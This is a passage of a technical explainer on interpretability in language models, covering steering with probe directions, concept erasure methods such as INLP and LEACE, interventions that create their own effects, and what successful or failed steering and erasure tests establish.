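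### Probe directions that do steer

The clearest success for trained probes comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves from records of Othello games. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes for "my piece" and "your piece", then added a probe direction to the activations to change the owner of one piece. A move in Othello is legal only if it captures a piece, so researchers can calculate how this change affects the set of legal moves. The model's predictions changed to match the legal moves on the altered board.

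This success may depend on the setting. The model's only task requires knowing the board, and a program can generate as many training positions as the probe needs, which reduces sampling error in the probe's weights. The experiment shows that a trained probe's direction can work for steering, but it does not show that this direction works better than the difference of means.

Dai and colleagues also steered a model successfully with a probe. They fitted the probe to only the top eight principal components of the activations, then made the smallest change to the activations that would give a new probe reading. At later layers of Qwen-3-1.7B, the model's predictions changed to match. The smallest change may have been enough because a probe restricted to these components can't give weight to directions in which the activations barely vary.

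### Why removing the weight vector is not enough

Erasure tests whether a model needs some information. The obvious method is to remove the part of each activation that lies along w:

x' = x − (w·x/|w|²)w

Removing each activation's component along w makes the original probe give every activation the same score, but a new probe can usually still recover the label. The removal changes the difference between the class means from Δ to Δ − θ, where θ is the component of Δ along w. The remaining difference has length |Δ| sin φ, where φ is the angle between w and Δ, so it is zero only if w is parallel to Δ.

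In the two-dimensional example with a distractor, the class means were (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the probe's weights were (1.424, −0.768), 28 degrees from Δ. Projecting out these weights leaves the means 0.95 apart instead of 2, and a new probe is still 58% accurate. If the angle were 73 degrees, the projection would leave about 95% of the distance between the means. If the model's behaviour did not change after that projection, this might be because almost all of the information was still there.

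Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in *Null It Out* with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a probe, project out its weight vector, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does much better than guessing. With two classes, each round removes one dimension, including any other information along it. In the two-dimensional example, a second round would leave nothing. Because INLP can remove other information too, Elazar and colleagues, who used it on BERT, compared its effect with that of removing the same number of random directions.

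Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues showed in *LEACE* (2023) that a concept is erased, meaning that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction, if and only if the class means are equal. For the log loss, this follows from the gradient. When w = 0 and b fits the class sizes, the negative gradient of the average loss with respect to w is π(1 − π)Δ, where π is the share of positive examples and Δ is the difference between the class means. If Δ = 0, the gradient is zero, and because the loss is convex, w = 0 minimizes it. If Δ is not zero, a small step along Δ lowers the loss.

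Marks and Tegmark point out what this implies for a projection that removes only one direction from data with two classes. To eliminate all the linearly readable information, it has to remove the difference of means. LEACE does this with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For two classes, its formula is

x' = x − (v·(x − m)/(v·Δ))Δ, with v = Σ⁻¹Δ

where m is the average of all the activations and Σ is their covariance. The vector v is the concept's filter, and Δ is its pattern.

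In the example, LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (0.54x₂, x₂). It replaces the first coordinate with the best linear prediction of it from the second coordinate, which contains no information about the label. The average squared change is 2.40, compared with 3.44 for deleting the first coordinate. Both methods make the class means equal, but LEACE keeps more of the distractor's variation.

Making the class means equal does not remove all information about the concept. If one class is much more spread out than the other, a nonlinear classifier can still tell them apart, and the model's later layers, which are also nonlinear, might too. The model may also recover the concept from tokens the researcher left unchanged.

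Different erasure methods can lead to very different conclusions. Ding and Zhang compared the next-token predictions of Qwen2.5-7B for 30 pairs of questions, one asking whether c causes e and the other whether e causes c. Removing the main directions in which such pairs differ reduced the gap between the predictions by 96.3%, while removing a random direction had no clear effect. They conclude that the model uses the directions they removed. But LEACE, an erasure method that targets the causal label, reduced the gap by only 21.6%. The directions they removed also contain other differences between the two prompts, such as word order, so the 96.3% reduction probably overstates the role of the causal label.

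### Interventions that create their own effects

A large step can push activations outside the range the model normally produces. Wu and colleagues found that larger steps made models worse at following instructions with every steering method they tested. Mallen and colleagues saw erratic results when they intervened in early layers, whichever direction they used, and suspect that later layers amplified the unusual activations. A changed output is better evidence that the model uses the direction if a random vector of the same length has little effect and the text remains fluent.

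Steering can also change properties other than the concept. In the two-dimensional example, the concept moves activations by (2, 0), but Marks and Tegmark's steering step for the logistic probe would be (1.55, −0.84). A later layer that uses the second coordinate would respond, even though the concept never changes that coordinate. Steering along the difference of means avoids this side effect, but it also shifts every confound whose average differs between the classes.

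An intervention can also mislead by working through a pathway that is normally inactive, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 or −1 depending on the concept, but has no effect on later layers. The second coordinate is always 0 on ordinary inputs, but changing it would strongly affect later layers. A researcher tests the direction v = (0.71, 0.71) by taking a negative activation, (−1, 0), and replacing its component along v with that of a positive activation, (1, 0). The result is (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1, which could mislead the researcher into thinking that the model uses v to represent the concept.

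Swapping either coordinate alone would have no effect, because the first does not influence the output and the second is 0 in both activations. Makelov and colleagues found real examples in language models by searching for directions that change the output. They recommend checking whether the effect remains after removing the part of the direction that has no influence on later layers.

In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also rules out some explanations that are intuitively correct. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Even so, the example above shows that a swap can produce an effect the concept does not normally have.

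The problem is probably less common for directions that nobody has optimised to change the output. The difference of means has no component along a coordinate whose average is the same in both classes, so it excludes a coordinate that is always 0. A lightly penalised probe can give substantial weight to a coordinate that varies only slightly, and steering along the probe's weights may then move that coordinate far outside its usual range.

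### What a success or a failure establishes

If steering changes the output as intended and a random vector of the same length does not, then some part of the steering vector affects the output on those prompts. This result does not identify which concept the vector represents. Marks and Tegmark took the difference of means between their likely and unlikely texts. On LLaMA-2-13B, this direction had an effect of 0.70 on false translations, almost as large as the 0.77 for the direction from city statements. Probable translations are usually true, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the model's answer depends on truth, text probability or both.

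Claiming that the model normally uses the direction requires more evidence. The change should stay within the range the concept produces in ordinary texts, and erasing the information should weaken the behaviour. It also helps to test cases where the concept and a suspected confound predict different outputs, as in tests of probes on new data.

Failing to steer the model along w is evidence against w only if some intervention at that layer and token could have worked. Dai and colleagues checked this by replacing the whole activation. In the first layers of Qwen-3-1.7B, on sequences that require a long history, even this failed to steer the predictions, although probes could already decode the hidden state well. The same happened in OLMo-2-1B. In such cases, a failure to steer along w does not show that w is the wrong direction.

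Ding and Zhang moved activations in Qwen2.5-7B along their direction by up to two standard deviations, and accuracy changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. Replacing the whole activation with one from a matching question that agrees with common sense corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. So the activation influences the answer, but a moderate change along this direction is not enough to correct it. Because the replacement was made at layer 27 of 28, it may copy the other question's answer, so it does not show that the model was using causal information.

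An erasure test that leaves the behaviour unchanged is also hard to interpret unless new probes can no longer predict the label. In that case, the model can do the task without the linearly readable information at that layer and token. It may still use the same concept in a nonlinear form or from another token.
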